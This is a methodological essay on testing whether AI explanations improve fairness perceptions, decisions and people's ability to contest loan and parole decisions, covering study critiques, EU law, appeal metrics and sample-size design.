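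Tong and colleagues did not test explanations, but their result creates a problem for researchers who do. A note might raise fairness ratings by persuading people that a difference between groups has an innocent cause, which is an improvement only if the cause really is innocent. Researchers studying the note should therefore ask participants why they think the groups differ, and check the answers against what the researchers themselves know.

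### The parole study

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an encouraging result about people's decisions. The researchers asked 48 American non-experts to decide whether to grant parole to a series of prisoners. The group contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The profiles came from the records behind COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, but the researchers altered them so that criminal histories were the same across sexes and races. They counted a decision as correct if the participant denied parole to someone who had gone on to reoffend or granted it to someone who hadn't.

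Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. They decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was against one race. The AI was simulated, and its recommendations were right half the time for every group. The amounts of bias shown in the charts were random.

For each participant, the researchers calculated accuracy for male and for female prisoners and took the absolute difference. They did the same for race. The average gaps fell sharply from one condition to the next, and the differences between conditions were statistically significant.

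| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap between the sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Average accuracy gap between the races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts reduced bias. But the number of decisions doubled from each condition to the next, and this alone would make the gaps shrink. Someone who tosses a fair coin four times with each hand will often get three heads with one hand and one head with the other, a gap of 50 percentage points, even though the choice of hand makes no difference. With a thousand tosses per hand, the gap will almost always be tiny.

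The paper does not report how large a gap to expect from chance, but it can be calculated. Imagine a participant with no bias, who has a 60% chance of being right about any prisoner. Working alone, she judges four men and four women. Her chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right for either sex are 2.6%, 15.4%, 34.6%, 34.6% and 13.0%. Combining every possible score for the men with every possible score for the women gives the chance of each gap:

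| Gap in accuracy | Chance of this gap |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 28.0% |
| 25 points | 44.2% |
| 50 points | 21.3% |
| 75 points | 5.8% |
| 100 points | 0.7% |

Multiplying each gap by its chance and adding the results gives an average of 26.7 points. The same calculation for 8 and 16 decisions per sex gives 19.2 and 13.7 points. For larger numbers there is a convenient approximation, where *p* is the person's accuracy and *n* is the number of decisions per group:

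Expected gap ≈ 2 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (π*n*) )

People without any bias would have produced average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, and the gaps in the study were 24.5, 17.2 and 11.0. The fall from 24.5 to 11.0 is about what we would expect by chance, so it does not show that the charts or the AI reduced bias. The same applies to race, since participants also judged 4, 8 and 16 prisoners of each race.

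The observed gaps are slightly smaller than the predicted ones, probably because the calculation is too simple. Half of the prisoners of each sex had reoffended, so someone who grants parole to everybody is right about half of the men and half of the women, and always has a gap of zero. People who lean towards granting parole will therefore have smaller gaps than predicted. If participants denied parole to 40% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others, for example, they would still be right 60% of the time, but the expected gaps would be about 24, 17 and 12 points, which are very close to the gaps in the study.

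Another of the paper's measures follows the same pattern. The gap between the sexes in how often participants freed someone who later reoffended was 36.6 points when participants decided alone, 27.1 with recommendations and 18.2 with the charts. This measure uses only the reoffenders, so the three gaps come from 2, 4 and 8 decisions per sex. If participants freed 60% of reoffenders, as in the example, chance would produce gaps of 36.5, 26.7 and 19.2 points.

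Before the study, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether the different numbers of questions would distort the results, and they report that the extra variability was not significant. They give no figures, and the result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, because a fall from 27 to 14 points among 48 unbiased people would usually be statistically significant. One possible explanation is that the simulation used signed gaps, in which a lead for men counts as positive and a lead for women as negative. Such gaps average out to zero for unbiased people, however few decisions they make. The researchers say they switched to absolute gaps after pilot studies because opposite biases would otherwise have cancelled out.

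The study's other main finding has a similar weakness. When participants worked alone, an average of 45% of their parole denials were correct, compared with 63% when they had the charts. But half of the prisoners had reoffended and participants made the right decision 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials taken together must have been correct even when they worked alone. The 45% average could have arisen if the analysis gave a zero to participants who denied nobody parole, which would happen more often with 8 decisions than with 32.

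The simplest remedy is to have everyone make the same number of decisions in each condition. With the existing data, the researchers could draw 8 decisions at random from each condition, balanced in the same way, calculate the gaps again, and repeat this many times. A correction for chance is also possible. If *a* and *b* are a person's accuracy for the two groups, with *n* decisions about each, the following quantity averages zero for unbiased people whatever the value of *n*:

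(*a* − *b*)² − *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*n* − 1) − *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

This can be negative for an individual, so only the average over many people is informative. It also relies on the same simplifying assumption as the calculation above, so equal numbers are better where possible.

Researchers can also combine everyone's decisions before calculating the gap. Schoeffer and colleagues did this in their study of professors and teachers, so chance variation in individual scores contributed little to the 19 points they reported. A combined gap shows whether people as a group favour one sex, but it misses individual biases that run in opposite directions.

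The test was too weak to show whether the charts reduced bias. With four decisions per sex, a person who is really 10 points more accurate about one sex than the other has an expected measured gap of 27.8 points, just 1.1 points more than someone with no bias. The charts also had nothing to do with the AI's recommendations, so even a real improvement could not have come from learning the truth about the AI, though the charts might at most have reminded people to think about race.

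### If people only feel more fairly treated

Suppose the bank's note raises applicants' fairness ratings while the model and the officers' decisions stay the same. The bank would sometimes be right to call this a success. If the decisions were already fair and applicants wrongly thought otherwise, the note has corrected a mistake. Yurrita and colleagues point out that people may reject a fair system because it seems unfair to them. An honest account of the decision is also part of treating someone fairly, so a bank that starts giving real reasons has improved its informational fairness even if it refuses the same people.

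If the decisions are unfair, the higher ratings harm people who would otherwise have objected. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that explanations can hide a model's use of sensitive information and so mislead people about its fairness, a practice known as "fairwashing". Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 refusals by a bank rest on an error, and that 20 of those 50 applicants would ask for a review if they were given no explanation. If a reassuring explanation reduces that number to 12, eight people who may well be grateful for the explanation lose the chance to have the error corrected.

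The bank can distinguish the two cases by testing the note on both fair and unfair refusals. If the average rating rises from 3.0 to 3.8 for fair refusals and falls from 3.0 to 2.4 for unfair ones, applicants are learning something about how the bank treated them. If it rises to 3.8 for both, the note makes unfair refusals more acceptable to applicants, and the bank should not send it.

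## Measuring a change in contestability

An applicant who works out that a bank unfairly refused her a loan still has to challenge the refusal and get someone at the bank to review and change it. Contestability is the extent to which she can do this effectively, so a test of it has to follow her case past the point where she understands what went wrong.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) distinguish recourse, which means changing the inputs to get a different result, from an appeal, which contests a decision as faulty. A bank helps an applicant with recourse by telling her that it would have approved her loan if she had owed £3,000 less. If she had already paid off that £3,000 before the refusal, she needs to appeal instead. A study that counts how many applicants eventually got a loan should therefore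 separate those who reduced their debts from those whose refusal the bank withdrew.

### Six steps from refusal to reversal

| Step | What to observe | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the decision | Share of applicants who can say what the bank decided and whether a model played a part | The bank, which has to tell them |
| Recognising a possible error | Shares of wrong and right refusals that applicants suspect | The explanation |
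| Naming a ground for challenge | Share of wrongly refused applicants who identify the actual error | The explanation |
| Filing the challenge | Shares of wrongly and rightly refused applicants who appeal before the deadline | Both |
| Getting a real review | Share of appeals in which someone with power to change the decision checks the evidence | The bank |
| Having a wrong decision reversed | Shares of wrong and right refusals that reviewers reverse | The bank |

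An explanation can help most with the second and third steps, and small differences in its content may matter. For example, the bank's records may still list a car loan that the applicant paid off last year. She can spot the mistake if she is told "Your debts are £9,000, including a £4,000 car loan", whereas "Your debts are high for your income" gives her little to check. The bank could test the two wordings on the same set of files, some with planted errors.

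Whether a refused applicant appeals depends partly on the explanation, which can tell her where to write and by when, and partly on how much time, money and paperwork the bank demands. Once she has appealed, the explanation has little influence, though a well-chosen ground for appeal may show the reviewer where to look. Researchers can check whether the review is genuine by comparing how often the reviewer upholds correct and incorrect refusals. A reviewer who upholds 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones is barely distinguishing between them.

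For people whom the bank wrongly refused, the later steps multiply:

Share of wrong refusals reversed = share appealed × share of those appeals that get a real review × share of those reviews that end in reversal.

Suppose that a note raises the number of appeals from 20 to 30 among 50 wrongly refused applicants, and that a real review catches 80% of errors. Other reviews catch none. The number of reversals then depends heavily on the bank:

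| Wrong refusals reversed (of 50) | Half of appeals get a real review | All appeals get a real review |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 8 | 16 |
| With the note | 12 | 24 |

The bank's smallest effect of interest was 10 percentage points, or five more corrections among these 50 applicants. The note falls short of that if half of the appeals are properly reviewed and easily exceeds it if all of them are, although it has the same effect on the applicants in both cases. A bank that recorded only reversals might drop a good note because its own reviews were poor. It would also miss that properly reviewing every appeal, without any note, corrects more errors than adding the note to the existing process.

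### What the law requires

Banks in the European Union must let people contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but when a company relies on the one for contracts or the one for consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

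The word "solely" matters in the loan case because an officer makes the final decision, which could put it outside the rule. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it. An applicant's rights may therefore depend on how closely officers follow the model.

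In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what such a person must be able to learn. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the company that made the assessment had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and the court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

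*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she can see. In *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing adds that she must be able to verify whether the data are accurate.

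An evaluator can test much of this by asking applicants questions with right and wrong answers, such as which of their data the bank used, whether any of it is wrong, and whether the result would have been different if their income had been £2,000 higher. Applicants who feel well informed but can't answer such questions have not received what the Court described.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that fits the loan officer's case better. Article 86, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role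 and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not give her a right to a review.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. For systems such as credit scoring, the postponed sections apply from 2 December 2027. One of them contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether that argument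 would succeed.

### Why counting appeals misleads

A good explanation should encourage some people to appeal and discourage others, so the number of appeals is a poor measure, although it is the easiest one for a bank to use. In a hypothetical study, a bank refuses 200 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. The table compares a bare refusal with an informative note and with a soothing letter that makes everyone 10% less likely to appeal.

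| | Bare refusal | Informative note | Soothing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused applicants who appeal (of 50) | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) | 18 (36%) |
| Rightly refused applicants who appeal (of 150) | 30 (20%) | 15 (10%) | 27 (18%) |
| All appeals | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of appeals with good grounds | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| Gap between the two appeal rates | 20 points | 50 points | 18 points |

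Appeals fall from 50 to 45 with either text. With the informative note, 10 more people with good grounds appeal, and 15 others are spared a pointless appeal. With the soothing letter, two wronged applicants lose their chance of a correction. A manager who wanted fewer complaints would still rate the two texts equally, as would a campaigner who took appeals as a sign of empowerment, because the total falls by the same amount.

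The total becomes even more misleading when errors are rare. If 50 of every 1,000 refusals in the earlier example were wrong, rather than 50 of every 200, the informative note would cut total appeals from 210 to 125 at the same appeal rates, because most refused applicants would have no error to find. It would still add 10 appeals from people who were wrongly refused.

The share of appeals that succeed isn't a safe substitute. If a letter discouraged everyone except the 10 applicants with the most obvious errors from appealing, nearly all of the appeals might succeed while 40 other wronged people never appealed. The bank needs to know how many people it wronged, including those who didn't appeal. It can estimate this by rechecking a random sample of all refusals.

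This analysis assumes that everyone agrees on which refusals are wrong. An applicant with no error in her file may still want to argue that the bank shouldn't use postcodes, or shouldn't use a model at all. Researchers should record such challenges separately instead of counting them as mistakes, and the bank should not count it as a success when a note discourages them.

### A lower desire to complain

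In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) counted a fall in people's desire to complain as a success. They studied systems that make one plan for several people whose wishes conflict. When someone asks why the plan doesn't give her what she wanted, their method calculates a new plan that does, and shows how it compares with the original.

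In the running example, Alice asks why a shared storage depot has no room for her bed. Including it would mean removing Bob's bed. Her bed is worth 2 points to her and his is worth 4 to him, so the swap would lower the total by 2. A short explanation gives only this loss, while a full one also lists the changes and what each is worth.

The researchers showed 207 computer science students two or three scenarios each, with results that were deliberately bad for the student. Students rated their desire to complain from 1 to 5 before and after reading an explanation. A comparison group read only a placebic explanation, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated."

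| Average desire to complain (out of 5) | Before any explanation | After the apology | After the short explanation | After the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing items | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Sharing out tasks | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Seating wedding guests | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Routing vehicles | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

In all four settings, both real explanations reduced the desire to complain significantly more than the apology did, so their content mattered.

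The result may even have been good for the students. Every plan was the best available by the system's own standard, so a complaint that a better one existed would have been wrong. For the same reason, the study can't show what effect the explanations would have when a complaint is justified. Nobody filed a complaint, so the ratings measure only an intention to complain.

If the system had recorded Alice's bed as worth 2 to her when she had entered 6, swapping the beds would raise the true total by 2, and she would have good reason to complain. The full explanation would show her the wrong figure. The short one would tell her only that her request would make the group worse off, and she might give up. In the task-sharing scenarios, the short explanation reduced the desire to complain at least as much as the full one, so designers relying on that measure would have had no reason to reject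 the short one. A better study would include plans based on planted errors and check whether the desire to complain falls for sound plans and rises for faulty ones.

A second experiment, with 40 computer science students or graduates, compared the full explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have had to be different for the person to get what she wanted. In the storage scenarios, the average desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 with the full explanations but only to 3.81 with the counterfactual ones. There was practically no difference in the wedding scenarios. Zehtabi and colleagues count the storage result in favour of their method. But counterfactual information is close to what the CJEU suggested giving people so that they can challenge a decision. Someone who wants to remain able to challenge decisions has no reason to prefer the explanation that leaves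 them least inclined to complain.

### What people say they need in order to contest

In a 2025 study, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors and asked what would help them contest a decision. The researchers based the interviews on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate.

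Each interviewee read a fictional letter from their own city warning that they had rented out their home illegally. It mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet that described the system and listed the factors that had raised their risk score. The largest were "Street code +3.87" and "Anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

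All of the interviewees first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors didn't tell them. They needed to know whether they had broken a rule, whether the city had overlooked their licence, or whether it was accusing them of a rental that had never happened. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." A list of factors explains how the model reached its score, but people accused of breaking a rule also need to know which rule it was and what the evidence is. A researcher who tested only whether people understood the factors would miss this problem.

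What else people wanted depended on what they could use. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they didn't see how it would help their case. People with more technical knowledge also wanted information about the data, so they could raise questions about bias or privacy. Only those with experience of fairness in AI wanted to challenge things like the weights of the factors or how the city had developed the model. Anyone testing the third step, naming a ground, should therefore accept several kinds of ground and report results separately by level of knowledge.

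Many of the needs were unrelated to the wording of an explanation. Interviewees generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Some thought that people who had received the same letter could compare their cases and find a pattern of errors. An individual explanation can hardly reveal such a pattern, because it covers only one case. Interviewees also agreed that citizens shouldn't be responsible for correcting the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. Their view about correcting mistakes is a reasonable objection to treating a high appeal rate as the goal, because a wronged applicant would be better off if the bank caught the error before writing to her.

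The interviews are good evidence about where people might get stuck, but not about whether giving them what they asked for would lead to more corrections. The interviewees all had at least a bachelor's degree, and the accusation was fictional. A few said they wouldn't have read the information sheet if the interview hadn't required it, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading the sheet. An experiment that makes everyone read the explanation could therefore exaggerate its effect on real appeals.

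### Experiments that stop at perceptions

Experiments on appeals have mostly measured what people think of the process. In 2020, Vaccaro and colleagues tested appeals against automated decisions to remove social media content. Yurrita and colleagues recount that offering an appeal did not make people see the process as more legitimate. In the later loan experiment about Kim, the right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness, but participants only read about that right and had nothing to contest.

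*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) found that human intervention improved perceptions of fairness, which also depended on who the decision-makers were, the type of model and where the data came from. These findings can help an organisation design a review that people will accept, but they don't show that a reviewer whom people consider fair catches more errors.

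None of these experiments measured whether people got wrong decisions reversed. In 2023, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju argued in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that researchers should study explanations in relation to people's ability to contest decisions. They proposed explaining the choices behind a system as well as its results, for example why its developers chose one source of data over another. They wrote that researchers still had to create protocols for testing whether such explanations help people contest decisions.

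### A mock-appeal experiment

A bank could also run an experiment with planted errors instead of waiting for real ones. Each participant plays an applicant and receives a folder containing payslips, bank statements and a credit record, followed by a refusal. Half of the refusals are correct, and the rest are based on various errors, such as a debt that the applicant has repaid, a default that belongs to someone with a similar name, or a lending rule that the bank has misapplied. The researchers randomly assign each participant a bare refusal, a soothing letter or an informative note, and let participants choose whether to open the message.

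Participants then say whether a model played a part in the decision, estimate the chance that the refusal is wrong, and mark the item they would challenge. These answers cover the first three steps. Next, they decide whether to appeal, which needs a cost, or they might as well appeal every time. Suppose an appeal costs £1 from their study payment and brings in £2 if the refusal really was wrong. Participants know this and know that half of the refusals are wrong, so appealing every time gains them nothing on average. Their average gain per refusal is then

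£0.50 × (share of wrong refusals appealed − share of right refusals appealed).

At the appeal rates in the earlier table, participants would gain 10p for each bare refusal, 25p for each refusal with the informative note and 9p for each with the soothing letter. The payment rewards them for telling good grounds from bad ones, not for how often they appeal. But for real applicants, missing an error that lost them a loan is usually much worse than filing a pointless appeal, so researchers should also report the two appeal rates.

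Loan officers who don't know which refusals are wrong, or what the participants received, then review the appeals. The researchers randomly assign each appeal to a full review, in which the officer has the whole folder and time to read it, or a brief one, in which she sees only the score and the appeal letter. Counting reversals for each combination of explanation and review would produce a table like the one with 8, 12, 16 and 24 reversals, but with measured figures instead of assumed ones. It would also show whether clearer grounds make reviews more accurate, which that calculation left out. The researchers should also count the right refusals that officers reverse, in case the note mainly helps people write persuasive appeals.

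Finally, participants rate how easy it would be to contest the decision, before they learn the result. If the soothing letter gets the highest ratings but leads to the fewest reversals of wrong refusals, the bank will know not to rely on the ratings. If ratings and reversals rise together across several such experiments, researchers will have some reason to use ratings, which are cheaper to collect.

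## Designing the study and analysing the data

A bank can test its explanatory note by choosing at random who gets it, then comparing the decisions of loan officers who have the note with those of officers who don't. If the bank instead sent the note to every branch that asked for it, better decisions there might be due to the note, but they might also be due to keener managers or easier files. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the same warning about schools that volunteer to try a reading app, and point out that no statistical guarantee can remove the doubt afterwards.

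Assigning officers individually usually makes sense. But officers who share an office talk about their files, and those without the note may soon hear that the model ignores missed rent. The bank may then have to assign whole branches instead. This takes more officers, because people in the same branch tend to make similar decisions.

### When everyone sees the explanation second

Officers can also serve as their own comparison group by working both with and without the note. This takes far fewer people, but the order matters. An officer who has read the note can't forget it, and one who has judged 20 files may judge the next 20 better whether or not they have a note.

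Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*. They studied Bayesian optimisation, a method that finds good settings for a machine by trying some values and using the results to choose what to try next. They asked 213 people to adjust a virtual egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg, starting from settings that an AI recommended. Each person cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change and within what range. They had up to five attempts per egg.

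| | First three eggs, no explanation | Last three eggs, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs cooked perfectly | 29% | 54% |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Total trust score (19 to 95) | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Familiarity, one part of the trust score (out of 5) | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| General propensity to trust, another part (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explanations improved performance, understanding and trust. They call the experiment fully randomised, but they randomised only whether each person's explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or text. Everyone first cooked without explanations, so by the time the explanations appeared, people had practised on four eggs, received feedback after every attempt and filled in the trust questionnaire once.

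The researchers tried to prevent learning by giving every egg different settings and never repeating an egg. That stopped people from reusing an answer, but they could still learn how the machine behaved, for instance that a heavier egg needs longer.

The trust questionnaire results suggest that something besides the explanations also raised trust. The familiarity items cover whether people already know or have used similar systems, which a first session with the egg cooker can change but an explanation hardly can. We also would not expect an explanation of one machine to change how much people trust automated systems in general. Yet both ratings rose significantly, and together they account for about 1.2 points of the 2.6-point increase in total trust.

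The improvement in cooking is more convincing, because the explanations gave people narrow ranges for the right settings and the success rate nearly doubled. But the study can't show how much of the improvement came from practice. A fourth group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown the effect of practice alone. If that group's trust score had risen from 58.6 to 60.4, the explanations would have added (61.2 − 58.6) − (60.4 − 58.6) = 0.8 points, less than a third of the apparent gain.

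### Reversing the order for half of the people

Another remedy is to show half the participants the explanation first. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, did this with seven charts of the kind that explainability methods produce, including a ranking of the factors behind credit-risk predictions and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. They showed 128 people each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by a language model. Half the participants saw all seven charts without the text first, and the other half saw them with the text first. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

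This produced 1,782 complete pairs of ratings. The text raised understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers estimated these effects with a mixed model, which here has the form

rating = β₀ + β₁ × text + β₂ × second pass + β₃ × order + γ(chart) + u(person) + error.

The effect of interest is β₁, the difference that the text makes. β₂ measures any general change between a person's first and second pass through the charts, such as the practice effect that the egg study could not rule out. β₃ allows for a difference between the two halves of the sample, and γ allows for some charts being easier than others. The personal term *u* allows for people who give high or low ratings to everything.

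This version of the model assumes that the text helps everyone equally, but average understanding rose for 56% of people, stayed the same for 19% and fell for 26%. When Truss and colleagues let the effect vary from person to person, the estimates hardly changed, but their confidence intervals became about 60% wider. The interval for understanding went from 0.27–0.43 to 0.22–0.48, and the one for trust from 0.18–0.33 to 0.14–0.37. The wider intervals are the ones to quote because they allow for this variation.

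Even when the order is reversed, people who have read the text once may remember it when they see the same chart alone, and people who see both versions can compare them and guess what the researchers hope to find. Truss and colleagues therefore also did a separate analysis of the first pass, when nobody had yet seen the other version. The gain in understanding was again 0.35 points, but the gain in trust was only 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.32.

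The researchers attribute the loss of significance for trust to lower precision rather than a changed estimate, but the estimate did change, and a gain of 0.26 would still have been significant at the lower precision. The overall figure is the average of the two passes, so the difference in trust on the second pass must have been about 0.42. Perhaps people trusted the model more once they could compare the two versions, or those who got the text second were more trusting to begin with. The first-pass interval includes 0.26, so the study doesn't refute the effect on trust, but the effect on understanding has much better support.

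### Why the chart study can't compare methods

The text raised understanding most for the circuit-board heatmap (0.53 points) and least for a set of short biographies in which highlighted words had influenced a prediction about someone's job (0.19 points). These results cannot show whether heatmaps need a written explanation more than highlighted words do, because each scenario came with only one kind of chart. A statistical model with separate terms for the scenario and the method would fit the data equally well whether the 0.53 was assigned to heatmaps, to circuit boards, or to any mixture of the two, and adding participants would not change this. The differences between the seven gains were also small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.43).

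To separate the two, researchers have to use more than one method in the same scenario. Five of the seven scenarios used tables of numbers, so Truss and colleagues could have explained the credit-risk model with both a ranking and a bar chart for a single applicant, and done the same for the heart-attack model. They decided against testing every combination because some would be unrealistic and the study would have become exhausting. They could still have tested some of the combinations, since no participant needs to see them all.

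### How many people

The number of participants depends mostly on the smallest effect of interest. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. For a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of studies where there is no effect, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is *d*, z₂ is 0.84. With *d* = 0.3, this gives 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group. An exact calculation by Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives 176. Because *d* is squared, halving it to 0.15 raises the number to about 700.

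Explainability researchers rarely report a sample size calculation. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that the 26 papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples than the 194 that didn't. The calculation also has to be for the comparison the study will make. Chakraborty and colleagues planned for 62 people per explanation format, based on an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That may be enough to compare people's scores before and after, but detecting a difference of that size between two formats requires 393 people per format.

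Taking the expected effect from an earlier study is also risky. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which presents a framework for testing explanations on people, uses its own results to calculate how many participants a future study would need. It gives 154 for a data set of German loan applications and 22,395 for another called RCDV, and suggests that the RCDV task gives noisier results. But the calculation starts from the differences the study happened to observe, so the larger figure could also mean that accuracy barely differed between conditions. The smallest effect of interest is a better starting point because it doesn't depend on chance variation in a pilot study.

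### Why 2,000 ratings are not 2,000 observations

If 200 people give 10 ratings each, the 2,000 ratings are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who trusts computers will rate most of the cases highly, so her tenth rating adds little to the first nine. If all the answers within a cluster (here, one person's ratings) were identical, collecting more than one would have no advantage, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out about patients of the same medical practice.

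The usual correction is the design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

design effect = 1 + ρ × (*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. If ρ is 0.4 and each person sees only one condition, the design effect is 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6, and the 2,000 ratings are worth about 2,000 ÷ 4.6 = 435 independent ones. An analysis that ignored this would report standard errors less than half as large as they should be. It would find a "significant" effect about 36% of the time when there was none, instead of 5%.

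The same formula shows how far extra cases can make up for a shortage of people. The bank wants to detect a fall in approvals of files with missed rent from 50% to 45%, which takes about 1,562 independent decisions per group. If decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, it needs this many officers:

| Files with missed rent per officer | Officers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,562 |
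| 10 | 297 |
| 40 | 192 |
| 100 | 171 |

Having each officer judge 10 files instead of 1 greatly reduces the number of officers needed, but going from 40 to 100 reduces it by only 21 per group and might make the remaining officers bored and careless. The bank will need at least 157 officers per group no matter how many files each one judges. It should also give every officer the same number of files in each condition, because unequal numbers can make fairness appear to improve by chance alone, as in the parole study.

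Correlation between a person's ratings becomes an advantage when everyone sees both conditions, because each person's general tendency to rate high or low cancels out. With one rating per condition and the same correlation of 0.4, about 105 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 350 split between two separate groups. In studies of explanations, the smaller sample often isn't worth it, because what people learn from the first condition will affect how they respond in the second.

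The choice of cases limits the conclusions too. Seven charts are a small sample, and adding a thousand participants would make the results more precise only for those seven. Truss and colleagues repeated their analysis seven times, leaving out a different chart each time. The gain in understanding stayed between 0.32 and 0.38, so no single chart was responsible for it.

### Attention checks and payment

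Online participants sometimes click through a study without reading it, so researchers include questions that anyone paying attention can answer. In the egg study, the instructions warned people that dragon eggs explode when cooked. Chakraborty and colleagues later asked which egg not to cook, and excluded the 12 of 225 people who got it wrong.

They asked this before showing anyone an explanation, which is the right time. If an explanation is so tedious that people stop reading, a check after it will remove those people from the data, and the explanation will look better than it is.

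Checks can also be faulty. In the chart study, 53 of the 128 participants failed at least one of three checks, and 41 of them missed a question about whether 2010 came after 1990. Most of those 41 passed the other two checks, and the researchers could not rule out an error in the answer key. They had decided in advance to keep everyone in the main analysis and to report separately on the 75 who passed all three checks, whose gains were similar (0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust). If the researchers had decided after seeing the results, readers would have had reason to wonder whether they chose the analysis they preferred.

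Payment affects how hard people try and what they try to do. A flat fee gives participants no financial reason to study a loan file closely. A bonus of 10p for each correct answer gives them one, but it also encourages them to approve any applicant who is more likely than not to repay. A default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns it, so approving an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would lose it money on average. To match the bank's incentives, the researchers could pay 10p for each approved loan that is repaid and deduct 30p for each default. Participants would then gain on average only by approving applicants with more than a 75% chance of repaying. The researchers should give everyone enough money at the start to cover any losses, and explain the payment rule.

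### Writing the plan down first

Preregistering a study means publishing its plan before collecting the data. For the bank's study, the plan should state the main outcome, the smallest effect of interest, the number of officers, the rules for excluding anyone and the statistical model. Without a plan, researchers can make each of these choices in a way that favours the explanation, often without realising it.

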